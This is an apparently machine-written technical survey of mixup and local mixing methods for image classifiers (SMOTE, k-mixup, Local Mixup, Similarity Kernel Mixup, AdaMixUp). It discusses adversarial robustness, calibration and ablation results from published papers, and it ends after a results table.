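# Training on mixtures of nearby examples, and the limits of mixup-style defences

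## What is being mixed, and what the classifier is assumed to do there

Mixup is a method for training classifiers, which are machine-learning models that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. Ordinary training uses real examples with their correct labels. Mixup instead blends two randomly chosen examples, blends their labels in the same proportion, and trains the model on the result. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to make classifiers more accurate and harder to fool with little extra computation. Some related methods, older and newer, blend only examples that lie close together.

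### Mixtures and hulls

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, so we can average two images of the same size pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 in a photograph of a cat and 100 in a photograph of a dog. A blend with weight 0.7 on the cat and 0.3 on the dog gives that pixel a brightness of 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. Doing the same at every pixel produces a cat with a faint dog laid over it. A weighted average like this, whose weights are non-negative and sum to one, is called a convex combination, or mixture, of the two images.

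The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations. For two images, it is the straight line segment between them in the space of all possible images. For three, it is a filled triangle, and for more, it is a solid with many corners. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the hull of a few such images spans only a few of the space's 3,072 dimensions.

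Labels can be mixed with the same arithmetic once they are written as lists of numbers, usually with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The blend above then gets the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog.

### From small clouds to random pairs

A loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model parameters that minimise the average loss on the real training examples. It constrains the model only at those examples, and a large network can satisfy it by memorising them.

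In *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000) proposed replacing each training point with a small cloud of possible inputs around it, all with the original's label, and minimising the average loss over the clouds. With a Gaussian cloud of width σ, this amounts to adding random noise to the inputs, and setting σ to zero gives ordinary training. For a linear model with weights w and a squared-error loss, the noise adds exactly σ²‖w‖² to the average loss, a penalty on large weights already known as ridge regression.

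The size of the cloud matters, and the distance to neighbouring examples is a natural way to set it. On a set of breast cancer data, Chapelle and colleagues set the width of each cloud in proportion to the average distance of the five closest training examples. With ten training examples, the error was 9.6%, against 10.8% for the best single width. With eighty, the errors were almost equal, at 3.7% and 3.9%.

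SMOTE, short for "synthetic minority over-sampling technique", replaces the cloud with line segments between neighbours. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, wanted to train on data in which one class is rare, such as a mammography set with 260 examples of the rare class and 10,923 of the common one. Copying the rare examples led decision trees to carve out tiny regions around each of them. SMOTE makes new ones. It takes a rare example, picks one of its five nearest neighbours in the same class, and moves a random fraction of the way towards that neighbour. (The published pseudocode actually draws a new fraction for every feature, which puts the new point somewhere in the box around the segment. The text describes the segment, and so does *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review that is still asking when the technique helps.)

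Mixup drops both of SMOTE's restrictions. The two examples need not be close, and they need not share a class. From examples xᵢ and xⱼ with labels yᵢ and yⱼ it makes

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from the symmetric distribution Beta(α, α), whose shape depends on α. As α approaches 0, λ is almost always close to 0 or 1, so the mixtures are nearly identical to real examples and mixup approaches ordinary training. At α = 1, every weight is equally likely. As α grows without limit, λ approaches one half, and the model trains on nearly even averages of pairs. Small values of α usually mix images only slightly. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of the mixtures have more than 90% of their weight on one image.

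Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best, and large values caused underfitting, meaning that the model did not learn even the training data well. Zhang and colleagues presented mixup as a form of vicinal risk minimisation in which the vicinity extends from each example to the others and the label changes along the way. Local mixing is any version of mixup that mixes only, or mainly, examples close to each other. It keeps mixup's changing label and mixes neighbours, as SMOTE does.

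### Three claims in one assumption

All these methods that mix examples assume that a classifier's output between neighbouring training examples is, or should be, the matching average of their labels. We can call this the interpolation assumption. It combines three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The constant-label claim is that if two nearby examples belong to the same class, such as cats, every point on the segment between them belongs to that class too. SMOTE depends on this claim because it gives every synthetic example the rare label without any check. The claim is about the true labels, and it can be false because another class may lie between two clusters of the same class.

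The linear-label claim concerns neighbours of different classes. Between a cat image and a dog image, the classifier's output should change at a steady rate, so that a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog gets 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Mixup also applies this rule to random pairs, however far apart they are. Zhang and colleagues argued that linear behaviour reduces erratic swings in the output away from the training examples, and that it is about the simplest behaviour one could ask for. The rule is hard to call true or false because most mixtures have no correct label to compare with, so it is better read as a preference about how the model should behave.

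The mixed label is plainly wrong when a mixture lands on or near real examples with a different label. This is called manifold intrusion. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) expected it to happen more often at large α, where mixtures tend to lie farther from real images, and linked it to models that are less confident than their accuracy warrants.

Another claim is that a model trained to obey either rule will be right more often, both on new inputs and on inputs altered to fool it. These two benefits need separate tests, because a held-out set of ordinary examples measures the first and almost nothing of the second. The original mixup experiments found some of each, but the resistance to altered inputs was mostly to weak attacks.

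"Interpolation" has a second meaning in machine learning, which is fitting the training data exactly, and work on robustness uses both meanings. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, define a δ-interpolating estimator as one whose prediction is within δ of the observed value at every training point, so δ = 0 is a perfect fit. They prove that, with noisy data, fitting too closely makes predictions needlessly fragile under small changes to the input, and that more data can make this worse. Results about exact fitting do not settle whether mixing helps, because a perfect fit does not determine the output between training points. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example fits perfectly, but its output jumps at the midpoint between a cat and a dog, which contradicts the linear-label claim.

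### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that for every network they studied and every image they tried, a barely visible change could make the network misclassify the image. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The result contradicted the seemingly safe assumption that a network that classifies an image correctly will also be right about everything very close to it. Random changes are far less harmful. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

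*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which puts a numerical limit on "very close". Suppose the classifier correctly puts an input x in class c. Given a distance measure d and a perturbation limit ε, an adversarial example is any valid input z with d(x, z) ≤ ε that the classifier puts in another class. For images, the most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value (the max norm, or ℓ∞), and a common limit on CIFAR-10 is about 8/256 of the brightness range. Euclidean distance (ℓ2) is also used. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which an attack finds no adversarial example within the limit. It is an upper estimate, since a better attack may find examples that a weaker one missed.

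Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells the attacker for each pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, in a single step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

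Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss. To explain why such a crude step works, Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. The step shifts its output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

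FGSM treats the loss as a straight slope all the way to the edge of the allowed region. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slope afresh at each one. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the point back to the nearest allowed one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where η is the step size and Π the move back into the region. The attack often starts from a random point within the limit. I-FGSM, which Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes as several small FGSM steps clipped to the same ε, is nearly the same thing. In their standard form these are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole model. A black-box attacker lacks that access, and may query the model or borrow adversarial examples made for a different one.

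### Training against attacks, and testing the result

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximization finds the most damaging allowed change to each example, and the outer minimization fits the model to the changed examples. If the inner loss is small for every allowed δ, no allowed attack can succeed. In practice PGD approximates the true maximum, so the guarantee is only as good as PGD's search. The CIFAR-10 model trained this way kept 46% accuracy under PGD, while most rival defences were quickly broken.

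Adversarial training works because it searches for the worst-case change to each image. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal combination of clean and FGSM images, the error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error between 86% and 91%, because a random change has, on average, no component along the harmful direction.

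A defence can also appear robust because it spoils the gradients an attack relies on, without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. For example, multiplying a classifier's final scores by a huge constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in roughly this condition, and dividing its scores by a constant let PGD work again.

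Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one in part. PGD-based adversarial training held up, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also warned that gradients are probably misleading if one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or if an attack cannot reach 100% success even with no limit on the perturbation. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still counts masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then breaks.

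The remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence it tests. But a defence can pass a test described as adaptive and still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, although the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

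AutoAttack automates the part of testing a defence that can be automated. Croce and Hein combined two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They ran these attacks on more than fifty models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for thirteen models. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. Failing it is close to conclusive evidence that a defence doesn't work, but a defence that passes still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

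### Errors on and off the data manifold

Nearly every possible grid of pixels looks like static, so researchers often picture natural images as lying in a thin region of the input space, called the data manifold. An on-manifold error is a mistake on an input that the data source could produce, and an off-manifold error is a mistake on a point outside that region. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) stressed that when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, there are many directions in which to step off it and build an adversarial example.

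Adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold, at least in artificial data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using data whose manifold is known exactly. Their points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 and radius 1.3, and the label is the sphere. They trained a network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million random ones, and saw no errors. Then they ran PGD, projecting every step back onto the sphere, and found errors. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the two closest of 10,000 random points there were 1.25 apart. They also proved that any model that misclassifies a small fixed share of the inner sphere has errors close to most points on it, and that these errors get closer as the number of dimensions grows.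 They acknowledged that real images may well behave differently.

Gilmer and colleagues did no mixing, but their spheres make it easy to calculate where mixtures would land. A straight segment between two points on a sphere runs through the inside. In 500 dimensions, the directions from the centre to two random points are nearly at right angles, so an even mixture of two points from the outer sphere lies about 0.92 from the centre, inside the inner sphere. At weights of roughly 71 to 29, the mixture lands on the inner sphere but carries the outer sphere's label. This is manifold intrusion from two examples of the same class, and the claim that the label stays constant is false there. Even mixtures of near neighbours can come close to the inner sphere. Scaled up to the outer sphere, the closest pair among 10,000 points would be about 1.6 apart, and their midpoint would lie about 1.01 from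 the centre, just outside the inner sphere.

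## Experiments that compare mixing near neighbours with mixing random pairs

In most experiments on small images, mixing random pairs clearly improves accuracy over ordinary training, while mixing only the closest neighbours adds little or nothing. If a classifier should behave simply between neighbouring examples, one would expect mixing neighbours to help at least as much, because an average label is more believable when the two images are alike. Distance is more useful for deciding how strongly to mix a pair than for choosing which pairs to mix.

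### The ablation in the original mixup paper

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that changes one part of a method at a time to find out which parts matter. They used CIFAR-10 and PreAct ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. During training they replaced each image with a mixture of itself and one of its 200 nearest neighbours, chosen at random. The neighbours came either from all classes or from the image's own class. Some versions averaged the two labels, and others gave the mixture the label of whichever image had more weight. They tried every version with two strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small, because the weaker one suits mixup and the stronger one suits ordinary training.

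| Training method | Test error (%), weight decay 0.0001 | Test error (%), weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Random pairs, averaged labels (mixup) | 4.24 | 4.68 |
| Neighbours from all classes, averaged labels | 4.98 | 5.26 |
| Random pairs from all classes, one label | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Neighbours from all classes, one label | 5.43 | 5.48 |
| Random pairs within a class | 5.23 | 5.55 |
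| Neighbours within a class (SMOTE-like) | 5.45 | 5.52 |
| Slight random noise on the pixels | 5.53 | 5.04 |

The fairest comparison uses the better weight decay for each method. The error is then 5.18% with ordinary training, 4.24% with mixup and 4.98% with neighbour mixing. On the 10,000 test images, that means 94 fewer mistakes than ordinary training for mixup and 20 fewer for neighbour mixing. Adding slight noise to the pixels does about as well as neighbour mixing, at 5.04%. The SMOTE-like version is a little worse than ordinary training, at 5.45%.

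The neighbour methods bring little or no gain, but none does much worse than ordinary training. Their worst error rate, 5.52%, is only about a third of a percentage point above that of ordinary training at the same weight decay.

The 0.20-point gain from neighbour mixing is also small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues reported one figure for each setting, the median error over the last ten passes through the data, without error bars. Later experiments with a similar network, repeated 100 times, imply that the error varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Mixup's advantage of 0.94 points is much larger than that.

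The table also shows the effects of two parts of the interpolation assumption separately. Mixing within a class enforces only the constant-label claim, and it barely helped with either neighbours or random pairs. Averaging the labels, which enforces the linear-label claim, helped more. With the weaker weight decay, it reduced the error from 5.17% to 4.24% for random pairs and from 5.43% to 4.98% for neighbours. So the benefit of mixup on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from averaging the labels, and it is larger for random pairs.

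The SMOTE-like result provides little evidence about how well SMOTE works on rare classes, because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class. The ablation shows only that the same recipe is a poor general-purpose way to improve an image classifier.

### Gaps between classes, and k-mixup

In *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport* (2023), Greenewald, Gu and colleagues offered an explanation for the weakness of neighbour mixing and a method meant to avoid it. They argued that an example and its nearest neighbour usually belong to the same class, so averaging their identical labels does nothing. Few mixtures land in the gaps between classes, where the network most needs guidance about how its output should change.

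One paper tested neighbour mixing on CIFAR-10 with 16 candidates for each image and 20 training runs. The error rate was 0.09 percentage points higher than with mixup. The paper does not report the error rate for neighbour mixing, but its best mixup error was 4.18%, so the rate was probably near 4.3%, well below the 5.6% it lists for ordinary training.

This result looks much better for neighbours than the earlier ablation, probably because the neighbours were not very near. Greenewald and colleagues describe pairing each image with the closest of k images drawn at random. The closest of 16 random images is, on average, only among the nearest 6% of the training set, whereas Zhang and colleagues drew partners from the nearest 0.4%.

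k-mixup keeps the preference for close pairs but forces some of them to cross between classes. It works on two random batches of k examples each:

1. Compute the squared distance between every example in one batch and every example in the other.
2. Pair the batches one to one so that the total squared distance is as small as possible.
3. Mix each pair and its labels with the usual random weight λ.

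Step 2 is a small optimal transport problem, which means finding the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another. In symbols, it looks for the pairing σ that minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x′σ(i)‖²

With k = 1 there is only one possible pairing, and the method is ordinary mixup.

This method differs from neighbour mixing in its one-to-one rule. Suppose one batch has five cats and three dogs, the other has three cats and five dogs, and cats and dogs form two well-separated clusters. Neighbour mixing can pair every cat with a cat by using some cats twice. One-to-one pairing can match only three cats with cats, so the other two must be paired with dogs. Greenewald and colleagues proved that for well-separated clusters the number of cross-cluster pairs is exactly ½ Σᵢ |rᵢ − sᵢ|, where rᵢ and sᵢ count the members of cluster i in the two batches. They also proved that for large k these pairs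 tend to join the parts of two clusters that face each other, so the mixtures fill the gap between the clusters.

The share of pairs that cross between clusters falls slowly as k grows. For ten equally common classes in separate clusters and k = 16, the bound in the k-mixup proof allows up to 53% of pairs to cross, compared with 90% for random pairs. Real classes overlap more, which would raise the share. At the batch sizes that worked well, k-mixup is therefore a compromise between local and random mixing.

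It was slightly more accurate than mixup on images. With k fixed at 16, the error on CIFAR-10 was 4.02%, against 4.18% for mixup. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with more classes, it was 35.67%, against 37.58% for mixup and 38.50% for ordinary training. (These are the best results over several values of α, for both methods.)

K-mixup's advantage over mixup was larger when the mixing was strong. At α = 100, which makes nearly all blends even, mixup's error on CIFAR-10 rose to 5.67%, no better than ordinary training, while k-mixup with k = 32 stayed at 4.48%. On an artificial "Swiss roll", where the points lie along a spiral, mixup at α = 1 had an error of 9.52%, k-mixup with k = 16 had 0.33%, and a network trained without mixing made almost no errors.

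The explanation about gaps fits these artificial clusters better than CIFAR-10. Greenewald and colleagues did not report how often neighbours in CIFAR-10 share a class, and the ablation by Zhang and colleagues suggests that many do not. Averaging the labels lowered the error by 0.45 points with the weaker weight decay and by 0.22 with the stronger one, but it would have changed almost nothing if nearly all of the 200 neighbours had the same label as the image. The lack of label changes may be part of the problem, but neighbour mixing also gives each image far fewer partners and moves it a shorter distance than random mixing does.

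### Local Mixup

Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, took a different route. Their method, Local Mixup, draws random pairs as mixup does and then gives distant pairs less weight in the loss. The aim is to reduce manifold intrusion. The loss is

Σᵢⱼ W[i, j] · L(ỹᵢⱼ, f(x̃ᵢⱼ))

where x̃ᵢⱼ and ỹᵢⱼ are the mixed input and label, f is the classifier and W[i, j] depends on the distance d between the two original examples. Baena and colleagues considered three choices of W:

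- a neighbour graph, with W = 1 if one example is among the K nearest to the other, and 0 otherwise
- a threshold, with W = 1 if d ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise
- a smooth decay, with W = exp(−γd) for some rate γ

With the smooth decay, γ = 0 gives ordinary mixup, and a larger γ makes the method more local. The weights were calculated within each training batch to save computing time.

#### A solution in one dimension

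Baena and colleagues worked out what the neighbour graph does when the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line that closes into a circle. Each point mixes with the K nearest points on either side. The output that minimises the loss at a training point xᵢ is an average of the labels from all the segments that touch it:

f(xᵢ) = (2K·yᵢ + S) / (K(K + 3)/2)

Each of the 2K segments that end at xᵢ contributes the point's own label yᵢ. The other K(K − 1)/2 segments pass over xᵢ between two other points, and S is the sum of their mixed labels at xᵢ.

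For example, if the labels alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, the best output at a point with label 1 falls from 1 when K = 1 to 0.8 when K = 2. When K = 1, no segment passes over the point. When K = 2, four segments end at the point and contribute 1 each, and one segment passes over it, joining its two immediate neighbours, which both have label 0. The average is therefore 4/5.

For K = 3, six segments end at the point and three pass over it. One of those three is the segment from before, with mixed label 0. The other two have length three, and each joins a 0 one step away to a 1 two steps away, so its mixed label at the point is 1/3. The average is (6 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/3)/9, or about 0.74. The correct label is still 1, but longer segments keep pulling the output towards the overall average of one half.

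Baena and colleagues proved that, in general, the output at every point approaches the average label of the whole training set as K grows. Raising K smooths out the individual labels, which a small K lets the model follow closely, so it reduces variance but increases bias.

The exact numbers depend on the formula counting every segment equally. A long segment should count for less at any given point, because it spreads its mixtures more thinly than a short one. The output would still fall below 1 in this example if the segments were weighted by density. A more serious limit is that segments on a line constantly pass over other training points, while segments between images rarely do. Baena and colleagues acknowledged that contradictions of this kind need not arise in higher dimensions.

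#### Spirals and images

Their first experiment used two interleaved spirals in the plane, one for each class. Long segments between points on one spiral often cross the other, so this is close to a worst case for mixup. They generated 1,000 noisy points per class, trained a small network on 80% of them, and averaged the test error over 1,000 runs. With the threshold version of W, they varied ε from 0, which is ordinary training, to 4, which is mixup. They also adjusted the batch size so that a small ε would not reduce the amount of data in each step.

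Local Mixup had the lowest error, followed by mixup and then ordinary training. Local Mixup did best at a threshold that kept less than a quarter of the pairs. The longer segments between paired examples were useless or harmful on this data, as expected from manifold intrusion.

The differences were much smaller on images. Baena and colleagues used the smooth decay on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They averaged the results over 100 runs for CIFAR-10 and 10 for the others.

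| Dataset | Ordinary training, error (%) | Mixup, error (%) | Local Mixup, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.98 ± 0.03 | 4.13 ± 0.03 | 4.03 ± 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 6.36 ± 0.16 | 5.97 ± 0.20 |
| SVHN | 10.01 ± 0.15 | 8.31 ± 0.14 | 8.20 ± 0.13 |

On CIFAR-10, Local Mixup improved on mixup by 0.10 percentage points, or ten test images. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST is the only dataset where mixup did slightly worse on average than ordinary training, and the intervals for Local Mixup and ordinary training overlap there.

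Baena and colleagues chose γ from a small number of candidates by looking at the test error. This weakens the case for locality, because picking the best of several test results makes a method look better than it is, and the advantage was only 0.10 points.

The winning method also only weakly favoured nearby pairs. Its best decay rate on CIFAR-10 was γ = 0.003, and in another of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, a distance threshold of 50 was enough to include every pair. If both experiments measured distance on the same scale, the weights ranged from 1 for identical images down to exp(−0.15), or about 0.86, for the most distant ones.

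Baena and colleagues could not get a lower error than mixup with the stricter versions, which used a neighbour graph or a threshold. In some cases they could not even improve on ordinary training. They suggested that some of the long segments are important for regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely, even if others cause manifold intrusion. This agrees with the ablation by Zhang and colleagues. The closer a method comes to using near neighbours alone, the more of mixup's benefit it loses.

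### Distance and calibration

Accuracy is only one thing to ask of a classifier. It also gives a confidence with each answer, and it is well calibrated if the confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the images it labels with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should have that label. Formally, calibration requires

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1, where ŷ is the predicted class, y the true class and p̂ the confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Lower is better.

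Strong mixup can worsen calibration even as it improves accuracy. In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.74% to 95.60%, but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.34% to 14.03%. Adding a penalty on the gradient of the loss reduced the ECE to 7.54%, without using the distance between the mixed examples.

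Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, tested whether choosing pairs by distance could help. They trained a larger network, ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In each batch they allowed mixing only between the closest pairs or only between the most distant ones. They kept the share of allowed pairs the same in both cases, which makes this comparison better controlled than the earlier ones.

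| Share of pairs allowed | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%), near / far | CIFAR-10 ECE (%), near / far | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%), near / far | CIFAR-100 ECE (%), near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.70 / 95.58 | 1.58 / 2.72 | 75.40 / 77.30 | 4.72 / 3.55 |
| 25% | 95.73 / 95.91 | 2.42 / 3.68 | 77.14 / 77.80 | 2.56 / 3.77 |
| 50% | 95.88 / 95.58 | 3.04 / 4.55 | 77.66 / 78.74 | 3.40 / 4.32 |
| 75% | 96.16 / 95.98 | 3.63 / 4.28 | 78.43 / 78.51 | 4.38 / 3.35 |
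| 90% | 96.31 / 96.28 | 3.71 / 4.38 | 79.24 / 79.14 | 6.02 / 5.32 |

For comparison, ordinary training reached 94.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.65%, and full mixup reached 95.97% with an ECE of 12.30%. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training reached 73.47% with an ECE of 13.00%, and full mixup reached 78.11% with an ECE of 11.92%.

Bouniot and colleagues concluded that mixing close pairs gives better calibration than mixing distant ones. Their results support this at all five shares on CIFAR-10 but at only two of the five on CIFAR-100, where the ECE often varied by a percentage point or more between runs.

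Distance also cannot account for most of the improvement over full mixup, because removing the closest pairs helped nearly as much as removing the most distant ones. On CIFAR-10, removing the most distant tenth of pairs reduced the ECE from 12.30% to 3.71%, and removing the closest tenth reduced it to 4.38%. Bouniot and colleagues mention earlier work that traced much of the benefit of selecting pairs to resampling, which changes how often each kind of example appears in training.

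On CIFAR-10, restricting training to the closest tenth of pairs reduced accuracy about as much as restricting it to the most distant tenth. This suggests that neighbour mixing does poorly there more because each example has too few partners than because those partners are close. On CIFAR-100, the closest tenth gave 1.9 points lower accuracy than the most distant tenth, so closeness itself also seems to reduce accuracy on that dataset.

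#### Letting distance set the strength

Bouniot and colleagues took the need for many partners seriously. Their method, Similarity Kernel Mixup, keeps every random pair and uses distance to decide how evenly to mix it. It draws the weight λ from Beta(τ, τ), with a different τ for each pair:

τ = τ_max · exp( −(d̄ − 1) / (2τ_std²) )

Here d̄ is the squared distance between the two examples divided by the average for the batch, τ_max sets the overall strength of mixing, and τ_std sets how quickly the strength changes with distance. For image classification, they measured distance between the network's internal representations of the images, which worked slightly better than distance between pixels.

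With the usual settings of τ_max = 1 and τ_std = 0.25, a pair at the average distance has τ = 1, so every mixing weight is equally likely. A closer pair, with d̄ = 0.8, has τ of about 5, which usually gives a fairly even blend. A more distant pair, with d̄ = 1.2, has τ of about 0.2, which usually leaves one image almost unchanged.

The best evidence here that distance is useful comes from comparing Similarity Kernel Mixup with weaker ordinary mixup. Similarity Kernel Mixup mixes many pairs less, which alone could explain its better calibration. On CIFAR-10, reducing α from 1 to 0.1 in ordinary mixup lowered the ECE from 12.30% to 2.02%, but it also lowered accuracy from 95.97% to 95.37%. Similarity Kernel Mixup with τ_std = 0.2 had an ECE of 1.81% and an accuracy of 96.29%. On CIFAR-100, it matched the 78.13% accuracy of strong mixup, and its ECE of 2.72% was slightly below the 3.06% of weak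 mixup.

On the much larger ImageNet, Similarity Kernel Mixup mostly improved calibration. With a ResNet-50, ordinary training had an accuracy of 76.06% and an ECE of 4.12%, mixup had 76.59% and 1.80%, and Similarity Kernel Mixup had 76.20% and 1.46%. With a vision transformer, switching from mixup to Similarity Kernel Mixup lowered the ECE from 5.81% to 3.89%, but also lowered accuracy slightly, from 72.00% to 71.83%.

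### What small image sets can settle

Ablations on CIFAR-10 are good for comparing complete training recipes, because they take little enough compute to repeat many times and every group found that mixup beat ordinary training. They are much worse for ranking local methods against each other. Ordinary training had an error of 4.98% in the experiments of Baena and colleagues, 5.18% or 5.53% in those of Zhang and colleagues, and 5.6% in those of Greenewald and colleagues. That spread is several times the 0.10 to 0.16 points by which Local Mixup and k-mixup beat mixup on this dataset with similar networks, so comparisons between different sets of experiments mean little.

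These experiments also probably didn't mix images that were really close. Calculations by Baena and colleagues imply that even the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are about 14 units apart, on the scale where a threshold of 50 includes every pair. They also noted that pixel distance is a poor guide to class, since classifiers that rely on it do better than chance on CIFAR-10 but far worse than modern networks. Greenewald and colleagues raised the same concern about distance in high dimensions, although applying k-mixup to a network's internal representations did not help.

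The poor results of neighbour mixing are therefore evidence against using it to train on data like this, with a few thousand images per class and distances measured in pixels. The linear-label rule might still help if the training set were dense enough for neighbours to be near-copies of each other, or if neighbours were chosen using a better measure of distance.

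## Proofs about when mixed labels teach the wrong answer

Mixup sometimes gives a mixture a label that contradicts real examples. On some simple datasets, these contradictions provably make a network misclassify its own training data. This does not seem to happen on standard image sets, and under other assumptions mixup provably finds better classifiers than ordinary training. The proofs also help to explain the weak results of local mixing, because mixing distant examples causes the contradictions but also seems to produce much of the benefit.

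### Manifold intrusion and AdaMixUp

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, coined the term "manifold intrusion" and illustrated it with handwritten digits. A "1" laid over a "5" at equal strength can look like an "8". Mixup labels that image half "1" and half "5", although the training set contains real 8s that look much like it. If the mixture and a real 8 were identical, no network could fit both labels.

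Guo and colleagues proved that the linear-label rule fails whenever a mixture of images from two different classes is itself a natural image. They assumed that every natural image has exactly one correct label, so the mixture's correct label is a single class, but the rule gives it a blend of two. The argument holds whichever class the mixture lands in, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog that was identical to a real cat photograph would also count as an intrusion. The proof doesn't cover pairs from the same class, although the concentric spheres described earlier show that their mixtures can also intrude.

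AdaMixUp, their remedy, learns which mixing weights are safe for each pair of images. It adds two networks to the classifier:

- The policy region generator takes two images and outputs a number a and a width Δ. Training then draws the mixing weight evenly from the range between a and a + Δ.
- The intrusion discriminator estimates whether an image is real or mixed. It shares all its layers except the last with the classifier.

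The total loss is the classifier's loss on real images, plus its loss on mixed images, plus an intrusion loss:

L_intr = −E[log p(mixed | x̃)] − E[log p(real | x)]

Here x̃ is a mixture, x is a real image and p is the discriminator's estimate. Training adjusts both added networks to reduce the intrusion loss. The discriminator gets better at telling mixtures from real images. The generator moves towards weights that make mixtures easy to recognise, because a mixture that is hard to tell from a real image raises the loss.

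| Dataset | Ordinary training, error (%) | Mixup, error (%) | AdaMixUp, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.37 | 6.92 | 6.21 |
| SVHN | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6 | 21.14 | 20.97 |
| CIFAR-10, a fifth of the training images | 7.68 | 7.88 | 6.85 |
| CIFAR-100, a fifth of the training images | 28.47 | 29.39 | 26.72 |
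| ImageNet, small crops | 53.00 | 54.89 | 49.17 |

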